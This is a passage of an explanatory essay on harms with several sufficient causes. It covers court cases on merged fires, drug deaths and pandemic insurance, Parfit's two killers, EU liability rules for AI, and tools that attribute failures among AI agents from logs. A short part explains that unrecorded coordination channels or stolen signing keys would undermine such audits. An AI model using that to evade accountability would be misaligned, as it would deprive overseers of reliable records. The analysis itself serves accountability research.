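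However, none of Taubira's individual voters was decisive. If one of them had changed their mind, Jospin would still have finished third, whereas her withdrawal would have freed all her votes at once. The result therefore had several but-for causes if we ask about the candidates' decisions to run, but none if we ask about individual votes.

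## How do law and ethics treat contributors when none made the difference?

Courts normally apply the but-for test, but have long made an exception for wrongdoers whose acts would each have caused all the damage alone. The best-known American cases are about fires. The exception determines only who caused the loss, and who pays for it is a separate legal question.

### Fires that merged

In August 1918 sparks from a locomotive started a fire in a bog near Jacob Anderson's land in Minnesota. He said it smouldered until 12 October, then flared up and burned his property shortly before one of that day's great forest fires arrived. The railway argued that fires of unknown origin would have destroyed everything anyway, and relied on *Cook*, an 1898 Wisconsin decision that had excused a railway in that position.

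In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway Co* (1920), the Minnesota Supreme Court refused to follow *Cook*. It held that if the fires of two railways unite, each railway is liable for the whole loss, even if either fire would have been enough to cause it. A railway is also liable when nobody knows who started the other fire, as long as its own fire was a material element in the destruction. A state statute made railways liable for their fires even without negligence, but the court thought the result would be the same without the statute. The court also doubted that the evidence showed two sufficient fires and assumed so only to decide the point, so the standard case on overdetermination may not have involved overdetermination.

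The Wisconsin Supreme Court later limited *Cook* in *Kingston v. Chicago & Nw. Ry. Co* (1927). A locomotive had started one fire, and another, about the same size, was of unknown origin. The fires joined 940 feet from Kingston's property and burned it down, and the railway had to pay for all the damage. The court quoted a treatise that compared such cases to two people who each fatally shoot the same victim, and called it "childish casuistry" to debate which was innocent because the other was guilty. Under the but-for test, both wrongdoers would escape liability, like Schaffer's two vandals.

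But the Wisconsin court did not object to excusing a railway that proves its fire merged with one started by lightning. This exception is hard to justify as a rule about causation. The equation for the forest fire is the same whether the second source is lightning or an arsonist, so the Halpern–Pearl definitions give the railway's fire the same status in both cases. The exception makes more sense as a rule about compensation, since the owner would have lost the property even if everyone had behaved properly.

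### The modern American rule

The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and academics, publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements. Its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* keeps the but-for test as its general rule in section 26 and supplements it in section 27. Under section 27, which Kohn (2022) quotes in *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes*, if several acts occur and each alone would have caused the harm at the same time, each counts as a factual cause. Each of the two shooters therefore caused the death, as under the original and updated definitions. The words "at the same time" exclude preempted causes like Billy's throw.

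Earlier Restatements also included a test of whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. Garmisa (2021) reports that the third Restatement dropped this test, and that its reasons persuaded the highest court in Massachusetts to use the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

Section 27 applies when we know that each act was enough to cause the harm, as with a firing squad of ten live rifles. Section 28 applies when at least one defendant caused the harm but the victim can't reasonably prove which, as when only one of the rifles was live. If the victim sues all those who exposed her to the risk, section 28 requires each defendant to prove that it was not the cause.

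Few modern cases rely on *Anderson*, perhaps because forensic evidence can usually show which cause came first. Kohn thinks infectious disease could revive it. In her example, Ellen, who has asthma, has lunch with two infected colleagues, catches COVID-19 and dies. One colleague doesn't know she is infected, but the other knows and comes anyway. Exposure to either would probably have been enough, so neither is a but-for cause. Under section 27, Ellen's estate could still show that the colleague who knew she was infected caused Ellen's death.

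### Twenty people push a bus

Read literally, section 27 doesn't cover the voters in a landslide, because no single vote would have elected anyone. The Restatement's official comments extend the rule to such cases. In one illustration, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over. All three count as causes, although any two could have moved the car and none could have moved it alone.

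In a larger example of the same kind from the UK Supreme Court, twenty people push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough, so no individual is necessary or sufficient. The court thought it appropriate to call each person's involvement a cause. If 14 were needed, the modified definition makes any seven of the pushers a conjunctive cause, since the bus would not have gone over without them. Each pusher is therefore part of a cause, with degree of responsibility 1/7.

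In *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled on a test case about businesses that lost income in the pandemic. Many had insurance against the effects of a notifiable disease within, say, 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed national restrictions even if nobody within that distance had been ill. The court agreed that the policies covered only cases within that distance, but held that every case in the country by the date of the restrictions was a separate and equally effective cause of them. A single case within 25 miles was therefore enough to connect a business's loss to its policy.

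In reaching this result, the court overruled a 2010 decision about a New Orleans hotel. Hurricanes had damaged the hotel and the city, and the insurers had argued successfully that an undamaged hotel would have had few guests anyway. Lords Hamblen and Leggatt, who wrote the leading judgment in the pandemic case, had both accepted that argument in the hotel case, one as the judge and the other as an arbitrator.

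The pandemic ruling rests partly on what the parties to an insurance policy could reasonably have meant, so it doesn't establish that every redundant contributor to a harm is liable. An insurer also agrees in advance to pay for other people's losses, unlike a defendant in a negligence case.

If a contributor can be a cause without being necessary or sufficient for the harm, even very small contributions may count. In the river example, Wright's method of dividing up the pollutant made a company a cause even if it dumped a single kilogram. Section 36 of the Restatement removes liability for a trivial contribution to a set of causes that section 27 covers, without denying that it was a cause. The exemption does not apply to a small contribution that passes the but-for test, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without it.

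### A stricter reading in criminal law

In *Burrage v. United States* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court declined to treat a contributor as a cause of death when his act had not been shown to be necessary or sufficient for it. Marcus Burrage had sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, who died after a binge that included several other drugs. A federal statute requires at least 20 years in prison if death "results from" the drug a dealer supplied. Two experts said the heroin had contributed to the death. Neither could say that Banka would have lived without it, although one thought his death would have been much less likely, and no expert said the heroin alone would have killed him.

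The government argued that it was enough for the heroin to contribute to a mixture of drugs that was a but-for cause. The court rejected this argument, which is close to the reasoning about the bus. It held that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, and that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The justices also asked how much a contribution would have to raise the risk of death before it counted, and noted that the government had no answer.

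The court illustrated this with a baseball game. If the first batter hits a home run and his team wins 1–0, the victory results from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, the court said, one would be surprised to read that the victory resulted from that home run. Under the modified definition, the home run is part of a cause of the 5–2 win, because taking away any three of the five runs leaves a tie. The court's intuition concerns how a newspaper would explain the win, which, as with John's coloured balls, is a different question from what contributed to it. But a judge has good reason to prefer the narrower reading of "results" when a 20-year minimum sentence depends on it.

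*Burrage* left the case of the two shooters open. The justices acknowledged that courts generally convict a man who fatally stabs someone while another person, acting independently, shoots the victim in the head, but they neither accepted nor rejected that rule. Burrage was still guilty of selling heroin, for which he faced at most 20 years in prison instead of at least 20.

State laws differ on unequal contributions. The U.S. Supreme Court cites an Arkansas rule under which a defendant's act is not a cause if it was clearly insufficient and another cause was clearly sufficient. Under this rule, Jane's half dose of poison is not a cause when Julie gives a full one. The same is usually true under the modified definition. An 1893 Texas decision, by contrast, required only that the act contribute materially.

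Criminal law can hold the obedient henchman who shot alongside his leader responsible as an accomplice, without relying on but-for causation or section 27. Tort law has a similar doctrine, "concert of action", which Kohn describes as reaching those who encouraged a wrong even if the harm could have occurred without them. Rosenberg and Glymour had asked for a general principle that separates responsibility from causation. These doctrines seem to provide one, at least for people who act together, but they don't help with strangers who happen to pollute the same river.

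### Who pays?

Finding that several people caused a loss doesn't determine how much each must pay. In the river example, 100 kg came from company A and 60 kg from company B. Suppose that both were negligent, that either amount alone is lethal and that a fishery loses $800,000. Both companies are causes under section 27.

Open Casebook's *Causation* explains that under *joint and several liability*, each wrongdoer can owe up to the whole amount, and the victim chooses whom to collect from but can't collect twice. If the fishery takes all $800,000 from B, B can usually then sue A for *contribution*, which is A's share of the bill. If a court divides the bill by weight, A owes 100/160 of it, or $500,000, and B owes $300,000. Under *several liability*, the fishery has to collect each share from the company that owes it, and the companies end up paying the same amounts as under the first rule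 unless one of them can't pay.

| Rule | Can A pay? | Fishery receives | A bears | B bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | yes | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Several only | yes | $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Joint and several | no | $800,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Several only | no | $300,000 | $0 | $300,000 |

The shares could also be based on degree of responsibility instead of weight. Each company's degree is 1/2, so each would pay $400,000. American courts often ask a jury to divide fault by percentage, which lets the jury charge more to a company that dumped deliberately than to one that had an accident.

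Joint and several liability seems fair to B, who would have killed all the fish without help. It is harder to justify for one of the twenty people who pushed the bus, who could not have moved it alone and may end up paying the shares of the other nineteen. The owner of the bus, however, did nothing wrong.

A Tennessee case shows how much a victim's compensation can depend on the rule for dividing damages. A three-year-old broke his ankle on ice and water that someone had spilled in a Wal-Mart. The jury put the damages at $2,625 and assigned 30% of the fault to the store and 70% to the unknown person who spilled the drink, which at first left the boy with $787.50. The trial judge then ordered Wal-Mart to pay the full amount, and according to Open Casebook, the state's supreme court agreed that a defendant can't shift fault to someone the victim has no way to identify and sue. Missing defendants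 create the same difficulty for dividing damages by share, even though the store's negligence was not redundant in the way B's pollution was.

Section 27 deliberately leaves damages to another part of the Restatement. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, sets out how a draft of that part handled them:

| | The other cause is also a wrong | The other cause is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Both act at the same time | both are liable for all or part | no position |
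| The other comes later, before trial | the first wrongdoer pays for the whole loss | the first pays only up to the later event |

The drafters took no position on a railway fire that merges with a natural one because two of their principles conflict. A wrongdoer should repair the consequences of the wrong, but needn't make up for losses that a natural fire would have caused anyway. So a century after *Anderson*, the railway's fire is clearly a cause, but whether the railway should pay is still disputed.

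Sebok also doubts the draft's rule for a later wrong. Suppose a careless cyclist ends the career of a basketball player who has five years left at $1 million a year. A year later, the day before the trial, a doctor's malpractice causes an injury that would have ended the career anyway. Under the draft the cyclist owes $5 million, but would owe only $1 million if a disease had done the same. Sebok doesn't see why the cyclist should pay more because the second event was somebody's fault. One answer is that the player otherwise couldn't recover the last four years' pay from either wrongdoer, since the doctor injured someone who could no longer play.

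### Parfit's two killers

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed the moral version of the problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His killers, X and Y, are in the same position as the two shooters. If harming someone means making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, neither X nor Y harms the man they kill. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He argued that an act that harms nobody can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

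This needs a rule for choosing the group. Otherwise we could add a whistling passer-by, since the man would also have lived if X, Y and the passer-by had all acted differently. Parfit therefore chose the smallest group for which the harm would not have happened if every member had acted differently. For the two killers, this group matches the conjunctive cause under the modified definition, which Halpern published 31 years later. Choosing the smallest group excludes the passer-by for the same reason that AC3 excludes the sneeze.

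Parfit's rule also has the same difficulties as the modified definition. When twenty people push a bus and 14 would have been enough, 77,520 different groups of seven tie for smallest. Each pusher still belongs to at least one of them, as each voter did in the landslide. Unequal contributions are more of a problem, because Jane isn't in the smallest group when Julie could have given no poison.

Parfit's rule also leaves out the obedient henchman, and one of Parfit's own cases shows why this is hard to fix. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life only by an act that also kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Y does so, but would not have if the man had not already been dying. X alone is then the smallest group, since the man would not have been killed if X had acted differently, and the rule rightly leaves Y out. But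 a henchman who shoots only because his leader orders it would likewise not have killed if the leader had acted differently, so the rule leaves him out too. Y, unlike the henchman, had a good reason to act, but a rule based only on who could have prevented the death cannot distinguish them on that ground.

Parfit's principle has a further gap when one of the causes is natural. If a boulder had struck the man at the same instant as X's bullet, no group of people could have saved him by acting differently. The principle then gives no reason to think that X acted wrongly, although X's shot was no better than before. The merged fires raise the same problem in law, but the gap is harder to excuse in ethics, because nobody is asking X to pay for what the boulder did.

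One reply is to judge X by what he could expect when he fired. He couldn't be certain that Y would shoot or that a boulder would fall, so his shot made the man's death more likely and was wrong for that ordinary reason. This reply works for most real shootings, but it fails for agents who correctly predict that others will do enough damage without them, like the hundred fishermen who each overfished because they knew the rest would.

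In *Group Morality* (1987), Frank Jackson accepted the conclusion that Parfit found absurd. He argued that the pair did something wrong, but that it doesn't follow that either member did. This keeps the link between wrongness and making a difference, but if only the pair did wrong, it is hard to tell anyone what he should have done instead.

Ben Eggleston (2003) argued that Parfit's discussion is inconsistent about whether taking part matters. Parfit agreed that a surplus rescuer should leave and save other people elsewhere, as the seventh crew member should in Brennan and Sayre-McCord's coast guard example. So taking part in a rescue seems to count for little when enough others are helping, while taking part in a killing counts for a lot even when someone else would have killed the victim anyway. One could defend the difference by saying that the rescuer has something better to do with her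 time, while the killer only has to refrain. But that defence relies on more than membership of the group, and much of what is wrong with X's shot may lie in his willingness to kill.

### Liability for AI systems in the European Union

A person injured by a defective AI system may be unable to prove which defect caused the injury, let alone whether another defect would have been enough to cause it. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 addresses part of this problem by making manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product.

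If two or more companies are liable for the same damage under the directive, the victim can hold them jointly and severally liable, and national law governs any claims for contribution between them. A company's liability is not reduced when a third party's act also helped cause the damage.

The victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but two presumptions can help establish the link. A court must presume the link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect. It must also presume the link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that the link is at least likely. The company can rebut either presumption.

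These rules do not yet apply as of 5 December 2026. Member states have until 9 December to put them into national law, and the rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for fault-based claims. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it later did so. The withdrawal has limited effect on cases with redundant causes. The proposal would have let courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did, but the victim would still have had to prove that the system's output led to the damage.

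The Product Liability Directive doesn't define a causal link. Suppose two defective systems from different companies wipe the same person's files at the same time, and either system alone would have done so. Each company might try to rebut the presumption by showing that the files would have been lost anyway. Whether that defence works depends on how national courts treat several sufficient causes. It would fail under the *Principles of European Tort Law*, which a group of scholars published in 2005 and which contain a rule very like section 27, but the Principles do not bind any court.

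## How can harm be traced when several AI agents each sufficed?

A rule that makes both companies liable helps only if someone can show that either system alone would have done the damage. When the systems are AI agents, which act by sending messages and issuing commands, the main evidence is usually a log of what each one did. Most automated tools for reading these logs look for a single cause.

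Suppose one agent controls the heating of a vat of medicine and another controls the acid supply. The first orders too much heat and the second too much acid. Both orders take effect at the same moment, and inspectors reject the batch. Either mistake alone would have led them to reject it. The equation has the same form as for the two shooters, with the bad orders in place of the shots.

### Tools that name one culprit

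The usual test for these tools is Who&When, a collection of 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating language-model agents. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts marked each log with the agent mainly responsible and the step where it made its decisive error. The best scores at the time were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

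Newer tools do better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) identifies the responsible agent in 74% of the 58 logs from a hand-built system and the exact step in 33%. On the other 126 logs, the figures are 67% and 50%. Luo, Ling and Fang (November 2026) report in *CoLFA* that their method found the exact step more often than ten earlier methods they re-ran. *When Harnesses Evolve, Which Models Should Follow?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained to beat a larger one by 14 percentage points on another benchmark, TraceElephant, but the score is still for naming the one responsible agent.

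Even a tool with a perfect score would not help with the batch of medicine. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and the tool names the earliest decisive error. This is the but-for test with a tie-break. If both bad orders had been needed to ruin the batch, both would be decisive, and the tool would name only the earlier one. When either order is enough, correcting one leaves the batch ruined, so neither is decisive and the tool has no correct answer to give.

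That is the result if the run continues from the corrected step, as Liao and colleagues assume. Zhang and colleagues also adjust later actions "to ensure correctness". If those adjustments include the other agent's order, correcting whichever mistake came first would save the batch, and the agent that made it would take all the blame because it acted first.

The experts who marked the logs often found that several agents had made mistakes, and they had to choose the most serious mistake. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases.

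Some newer work doesn't assume that a failure has a single cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) evaluates several failure-inducing steps in a run, although listing them doesn't show whether fixing one would have been enough. The customer-service system in *CARE* (2026) re-runs failures where feasible, varying the model, its instructions and its tools independently. If it can't isolate a cause, it keeps a "multi-cause or unknown" label. This is more honest than naming one cause, but an engineer who tests two sufficient faults one at a time can still miss both, because fixing either alone doesn't prevent the failure.

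### Four runs and six patterns

The simplest remedy is to remove both orders at once. *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System* (Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025) defines overdetermination by comparing four runs: the actual one, one without the first event, one without the second and one without either. Two events overdetermine an outcome if it happens in the first three runs but not the fourth.

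The heat and acid orders meet this definition, but so would an order and a backup that never took effect. Sarmiento and colleagues therefore also ask whether both chains of events finished, whether they worked through the same condition, and which finished first. The answers give six types, which the table applies to the vat.

| Type | What happens in the vat |
|---|---|
| Early preemption | the heat order closes the acid valve |
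| Late preemption | inspectors reject the overheated batch and drain the vat before the acid arrives |
| Synchronous duplicative | heat and acid pass their limits together |
| Asynchronous duplicative | heat passes its limit first and acid later, both before the inspection |
| Symmetric | both agents order too much heat, and both orders take effect together |
| Trumping | one agent overheats the vat, and the other then orders too much heat as well |

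The original example belongs in the third row. It is still symmetric overdetermination in the wider sense, because neither order pre-empts the other.

The type can depend on the model. In one of their examples, two bridges collapse into a river and a boat has to stop. If the boat stops because there is an obstacle in front of it, the nearer bridge pre-empts the farther one. If it stops because the river is blocked, the case is symmetric or trumping when the model has a single variable for the blockage, and duplicative when it has a separate variable for each bridge. Likewise, a log that records only "batch out of specification" would move the heat and acid orders from the third row to the fifth.

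### Counting the moves left to another agent

George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, measure influence by how far some agents restrict the choices of another. They designed the measure for robots, vehicles and pedestrians that might collide. For a group *G* and an affected agent *j*, it is

(*n*ⱼ(*G* as expected) − *n*ⱼ(actual)) / (*n*ⱼ(*G* as expected) + *ε*)

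where *n*ⱼ is the number of moves open to *j*. "As expected" means that every member of *G* does what people would expect of it while everyone else acts as they actually did. The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero.

In the medicine example, suppose a third agent packs the batch and can choose among four packing lines if it is good, but can only throw it away if it is bad. If the heating agent alone had behaved as expected, the batch would still have been bad and the packer would still have had one move, so the heating agent scores (1 − 1)/1 = 0. The acid agent also scores 0. If both had behaved as expected, the packer would have had four moves instead of one, so the pair scores (4 − 1)/4 = 3/4. If ruining the batch had required both bad orders, each agent would score 3/4 by itself.

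George and colleagues distinguish four kinds of influence:

- *Solo*: an agent restricts the affected agent by itself.
- *Coupled*: a group restricts the affected agent, although no member does so alone. The heating and acid agents are an example.
- *Mediated*: an agent has no effect alone but adds to the restriction from others.
- *Mediated coupled*: a group adds to the restriction from others, although no member of the group would add anything alone.

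Their algorithm puts solo and coupled influences in the top tier and influences that depend on them in lower tiers. In their main example, a robot crosses the path of seven pedestrians. It restricts three of them by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure. For example, the robot and one pedestrian together take two moves away from another pedestrian, who would get neither back if only one of the two had stayed still.

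They also simulated three kinds of traffic at an intersection, with eight agents and 250 cases of each kind. The group measure detected the most additional influences when agents crossed aggressively from random starting points, fewer when they moved gently in one direction, and fewest when they started on one side and moved at random. Additional influences were less common when agents were farther apart.

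The group measure always identifies at least as many agents as the individual one, so these results show where joint influence occurs, but not whether the extra agents should count as responsible. The simulated agents also moved on a grid and didn't adapt to one another.

The score depends heavily on what each agent is expected to do. In the simulations, the expected move was always to stay still. Suppose that faulty instructions told a factory's heating agent to give the order it gave. It then did what was expected, and the batch would be bad even if both agents had done so. The pair's score falls to 0, so the harm is no longer traced to the acid agent, even though it disobeyed its instructions.

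### A joint cause with a grade of 1/2

*Audita* (Du and Chen, August 2026) is a system that looks for joint causes directly. It requires each agent to sign its messages and to state which earlier messages it is acting on and what effect it intends. After an accident, Audita proceeds in three steps.

1. *Screening.* It discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. If a locked valve had kept the acid out, the acid order would drop out here.
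2. *Grading.* It applies the modified definition to the remaining commands. The batch is still bad if we remove the heat order and hold the acid order at its actual value, but removing both orders saves it. The two orders are therefore a conjunctive cause with two members, and each agent gets a grade of 1/2.
3. *Re-running.* It runs the incident again without the two orders and reports them as a cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a set margin.

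If both orders had been needed to ruin the batch, each agent would get a grade of 1. As with the degree of responsibility, the grades are not shares.

Du and Chen work through a similar case in which two planning agents each propose an unsafe plan, a dispatcher turns the proposals into one command and a robot carries it out. The planners each get a grade of 1/2, but the dispatcher and the robot each get 1, because the accident needed both of them. If these grades measured guilt, the dispatcher and the robot would be guiltier than the planners. Audita therefore labels agents that only pass on instructions as conduits. It also checks separately whether each agent breached a duty, and it finds an agent culpable only if the agent did so and has a grade above 0.

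The main test was CulpaBench, a set of incidents in a simulated factory. The table gives each method's error, the distance between the grades it produced and the correct ones.

| Method | Two commands, each sufficient | Average over five kinds of incident |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Audita without the duty check | 0.667 | 0.367 |
| Language model as judge (best format) | 0.500 | 0.303 |
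| Shapley value | 0.833 | 0.452 |
| Changing one command at a time | 1.000 | 0.433 |

Du and Chen computed the correct grades with the same rule that Audita uses, although they programmed it separately. Audita's perfect scores therefore show that it applies the rule accurately, but not that 1/2 is the right answer. The second row also shows that much of Audita's advantage comes from checking duties, not from its definition of causation.

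Two other comparisons don't depend on the exact grade. In one, both commands are again in the log, but a lock stops the second from taking effect. The log is identical to the one produced when both commands work, so no method that uses only the text can get both cases right. In the other, no agent caused the accident. Audita named nobody in 300 such cases, while the language-model judges named someone every time, although the prompt allowed them to answer "NONE".

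Du and Chen also tested Audita on language models that solve school mathematics problems in teams. Audita's error was 0.159, against 0.223 for the Shapley value and 0.589 for the language-model judge. But 95% to 98% of these failures involved both a solver that made a mistake and an aggregator that should have caught it but didn't. Correcting either would usually have prevented the failure, so most of these failures had two but-for causes.

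The evidence on redundant commands comes entirely from the simulated factory. Du and Chen based most of its incidents on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none of the records contained symmetric overdetermination. When an accident involved several failures, all of them were necessary. Du and Chen took the redundant case from law and philosophy instead. The records are a small sample of mostly industrial accidents, and teams of AI agents may fail differently, but there is not yet evidence that these teams often cause harm that each of several agents would have caused alone.

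Audita's guarantees rest on three assumptions:

- Investigators can re-run the whole system exactly.
- Agents influence one another only through recorded messages.
- Nobody has stolen the keys that agents use to sign messages, so a signature identifies the sender.

The first assumption fails for Who&When, because nobody can re-run its logs. A reduced version of Audita that only reads the logs identified the right agent 41% of the time, while the same language model scored between 41% and 51% when used as an ordinary judge. Audita's advantage therefore depends on re-running the incident.

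### Hansard's residual

In *HANSARD*, also from August 2026, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues take a different approach. They propose a way to measure how much of a harm came from the combination of agents. They call it "an architecture, not a system" and report no tests.

For any set of agents *S*, let *v*(*S*) be the fall in the probability of harm when one replays the incident with every agent in *S* silent. The other agents are free to react. The *synergy residual* is

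*ρ* = (*v*(all agents) − sum of *v*(each agent alone)) / *v*(all agents)

It applies only if silencing all the agents reduces the risk. If we count just the heating and acid agents, the results are:

| Case | *v*(both) | *v*(heating) | *v*(acid) | *ρ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either order is enough | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Only the heat order matters | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| It takes both orders | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

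The residual therefore differs between the first row and the last, while the Shapley value gives each agent 1/2 in both. Hansard reports the residual and the Shapley value side by side.

But the residual is 1 whether two agents were each sufficient or a hundred were. It is also 1 in a case of preemption, where one agent does the damage and a backup would otherwise have done it. The residual can also hide redundancy. In Du and Chen's case with two planners, a dispatcher and a robot, silencing either planner changes nothing, but silencing the dispatcher or the robot prevents the accident. The residual is therefore (1 − 2)/1 = −1, the same as for the vat when both orders are needed and there is no redundancy. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied how the residual behaves in mixed cases like this.

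Hansard also uses the modified definition to search for individual causes. It silences one candidate while holding some other events at their recorded values, and counts the candidate as a cause if the risk of harm falls significantly. This works when a backup never acted. In one such case, the acid agent would have ruined the batch only if the heating agent hadn't. If we hold the acid agent's inaction fixed, silencing the heating agent saves the batch.

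When both agents acted, the search finds neither. As with the lightning and the match, removing only one of the two orders leaves the batch ruined, whether we hold the other order at its actual value or leave it free. An extra variable for "acid alone ruined the batch" could change this, as "match alone" did for the forest fire, but an ordinary log has no such entry.

Under Hansard's rules, this result means only that the search found no cause within its limits, not that the agents are innocent. From this result and a residual of 1, an investigator could conclude that the agents ruined the batch jointly. But under the modified definition the pair is a cause, and Hansard could find the pair by testing groups of events as candidates, as Audita does.

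Sardianos and colleagues also decline to report a degree of responsibility, because the usual formula doesn't fit the modified definition. The version of the formula for team plans does fit it, and Audita's grade of 1/2 follows that version.

### Records, replay and a baseline

All three methods recognise that the two orders ruined the batch together, but they need different things to do so.

| | Group action-space reduction | Audita | Hansard |
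|---|---|---|---|
| Result if either order is enough | agents 0, pair 3/4 | 1/2 each | residual 1 |
| Result if it takes both | 3/4 each | 1 each | residual −1 |
| Records | situation and actions of every agent | signed messages, their effects and each agent's duties | model calls, tool calls, messages, memory changes and delegations |
| Replay | recount of the available moves | exact if possible, otherwise statistical | repeated runs with agents silent |
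| Baseline | expected behaviour | command absent, with duties judged separately | agent silent |

A missing record about one agent can change another agent's grade. If the acid order is missing from Audita's record but other entries show that it existed, the heating agent's grade becomes a range from 1/2 to 1, because that agent may have been the only cause. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility, though it never assigned too much to anyone. Hansard would number the entries on each channel so that an omission leaves a gap, but this doesn't reveal messages sent through an unrecorded channel.

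Replay is harder for language models than for ordinary software, because the same model can respond differently to the same input. Exact replay requires the same model weights, random seeds and tool versions. Du and Chen also had to run replays one at a time, because running several together changes the order of rounding and can alter the output.

If the operator doesn't control the model, investigators have to compare how often the harm occurs in repeated runs. By Audita's formula, at 95% confidence, the measured fall in risk must exceed the set margin by about 30 percentage points with 100 runs of each version, or by about 9 with 1,000 runs of each. The test still works if removing both orders always saves the batch, but it could miss agents that only made the harm somewhat more likely. If a provider changes its model without notice, the replays may not represent the original incident,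 and Sardianos and colleagues would then withhold any claim about causes.

Tracing harm also requires choosing what to compare each agent's behaviour with, which better records can't settle. Suppose the medicine also spoils if nobody heats it. Silencing both agents then wouldn't have saved the batch, so Hansard's residual would be undefined and Audita wouldn't find the two orders to be a joint cause. Replacing both orders with correct ones would have saved the batch. Comparing agents with their expected behaviour avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide what to expect. Audita's separate check on duties involves a similar choice. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

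The number of groups to test is another practical limit. Logs in LongRCA, one of the benchmarks that Luo and colleagues use, average 156 steps. For a log of that length, removing every pair of steps would take 12,090 runs, and removing every group of three would take 620,620. Screening out commands that had no effect leaves fewer candidates, but the search time still grows quickly with the number that remain. Audita took about one second with eight candidates and 62 seconds with 14, roughly doubling with each one added. If that rate continued, 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

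## What follows for harm from large numbers of AI systems?

Testing every group of events soon becomes impractical, but we can count instead of searching if all the contributors are alike. Suppose 10,000 AI systems each send the same number of requests to a public website, and 1,000 of them would have been enough to take it offline. By the formula for votes, each conjunctive cause under the modified definition has

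10,000 − 1,000 + 1 = 9,001

members. Every system is part of a cause, with degree of responsibility 1/9,001. The number of conjunctive causes has more than 1,400 digits, but nobody needs to list them, because any 9,001 of the systems form one.

If 9,000 of the 10,000 operators switched their systems off, the other 1,000 would still take the website down. Appeals to individual operators will therefore prevent the outage only if more than nine in ten comply, so a limit at the website is more promising.

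Degrees of responsibility are less useful for dividing the cost of the damage, because they are not shares of it. If 10,000 systems split the cost equally, each would be charged 1/10,000 of it.

The 1/9,001 figure also doesn't settle whether an operator should run its system. That depends partly on the chance that the system will make the difference between an outage and no outage. If the operator knows that 9,999 others are running, the chance is 0. If it thinks every number of others from 0 to 9,999 is equally likely, the chance is 1 in 10,000, because its system makes the difference only when exactly 999 others are running. In that second case, if an outage would cost $10 million, running the system adds $1,000 to the expected damage.

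All this assumes that the site is either up or down. If each request makes the site a little slower, each system is a but-for cause of some of the delay.

### One source behind many systems

The count also treats the systems as independent, although many may run the same AI model or follow the same instruction. Let *M* be 1 if a developer releases a model with a fault that makes it send too many requests, and suppose that each system sends them if and only if *M* is 1. Setting *M* to 0 stops all 10,000 systems, so the faulty release is a but-for cause with degree 1, like the captain's order to his riflemen. Each group of 9,001 systems is still a cause, so tracing the outage to the developer doesn't remove the systems from the explanation.

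If some systems run faulty AI model A and others run faulty AI model B, the result depends on how many run each. The table's causal model has one variable for each fault and none for the individual systems.

| Systems running A | Systems running B | If only A is corrected | If only B is corrected | Cause under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 500 | site stays up | outage | A's fault |
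| 6,000 | 4,000 | outage | outage | both faults together |

In the first row, B is like company B in the river example where it takes 80 kg to kill the fish. In the second, the two developers are like the two shooters, and neither could have prevented the outage by correcting its own model.

Using several AI models therefore offers protection only if they don't share faults. If the operators would otherwise have chosen a rival with the same fault, releasing the first model is not a but-for cause of the harm. It can still be a cause under the modified definition, for the same reason that Suzy's throw is.

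### How alike are different models' errors?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On the leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, which had 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same developer agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even after allowing for shared developers and designs.

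They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. An interview at any one firm would have prevented this harm, so it is not overdetermined, and each rejection is a but-for cause, like each bystander's failure to help. Shared errors can produce this kind of harm as well as overdetermined harm.

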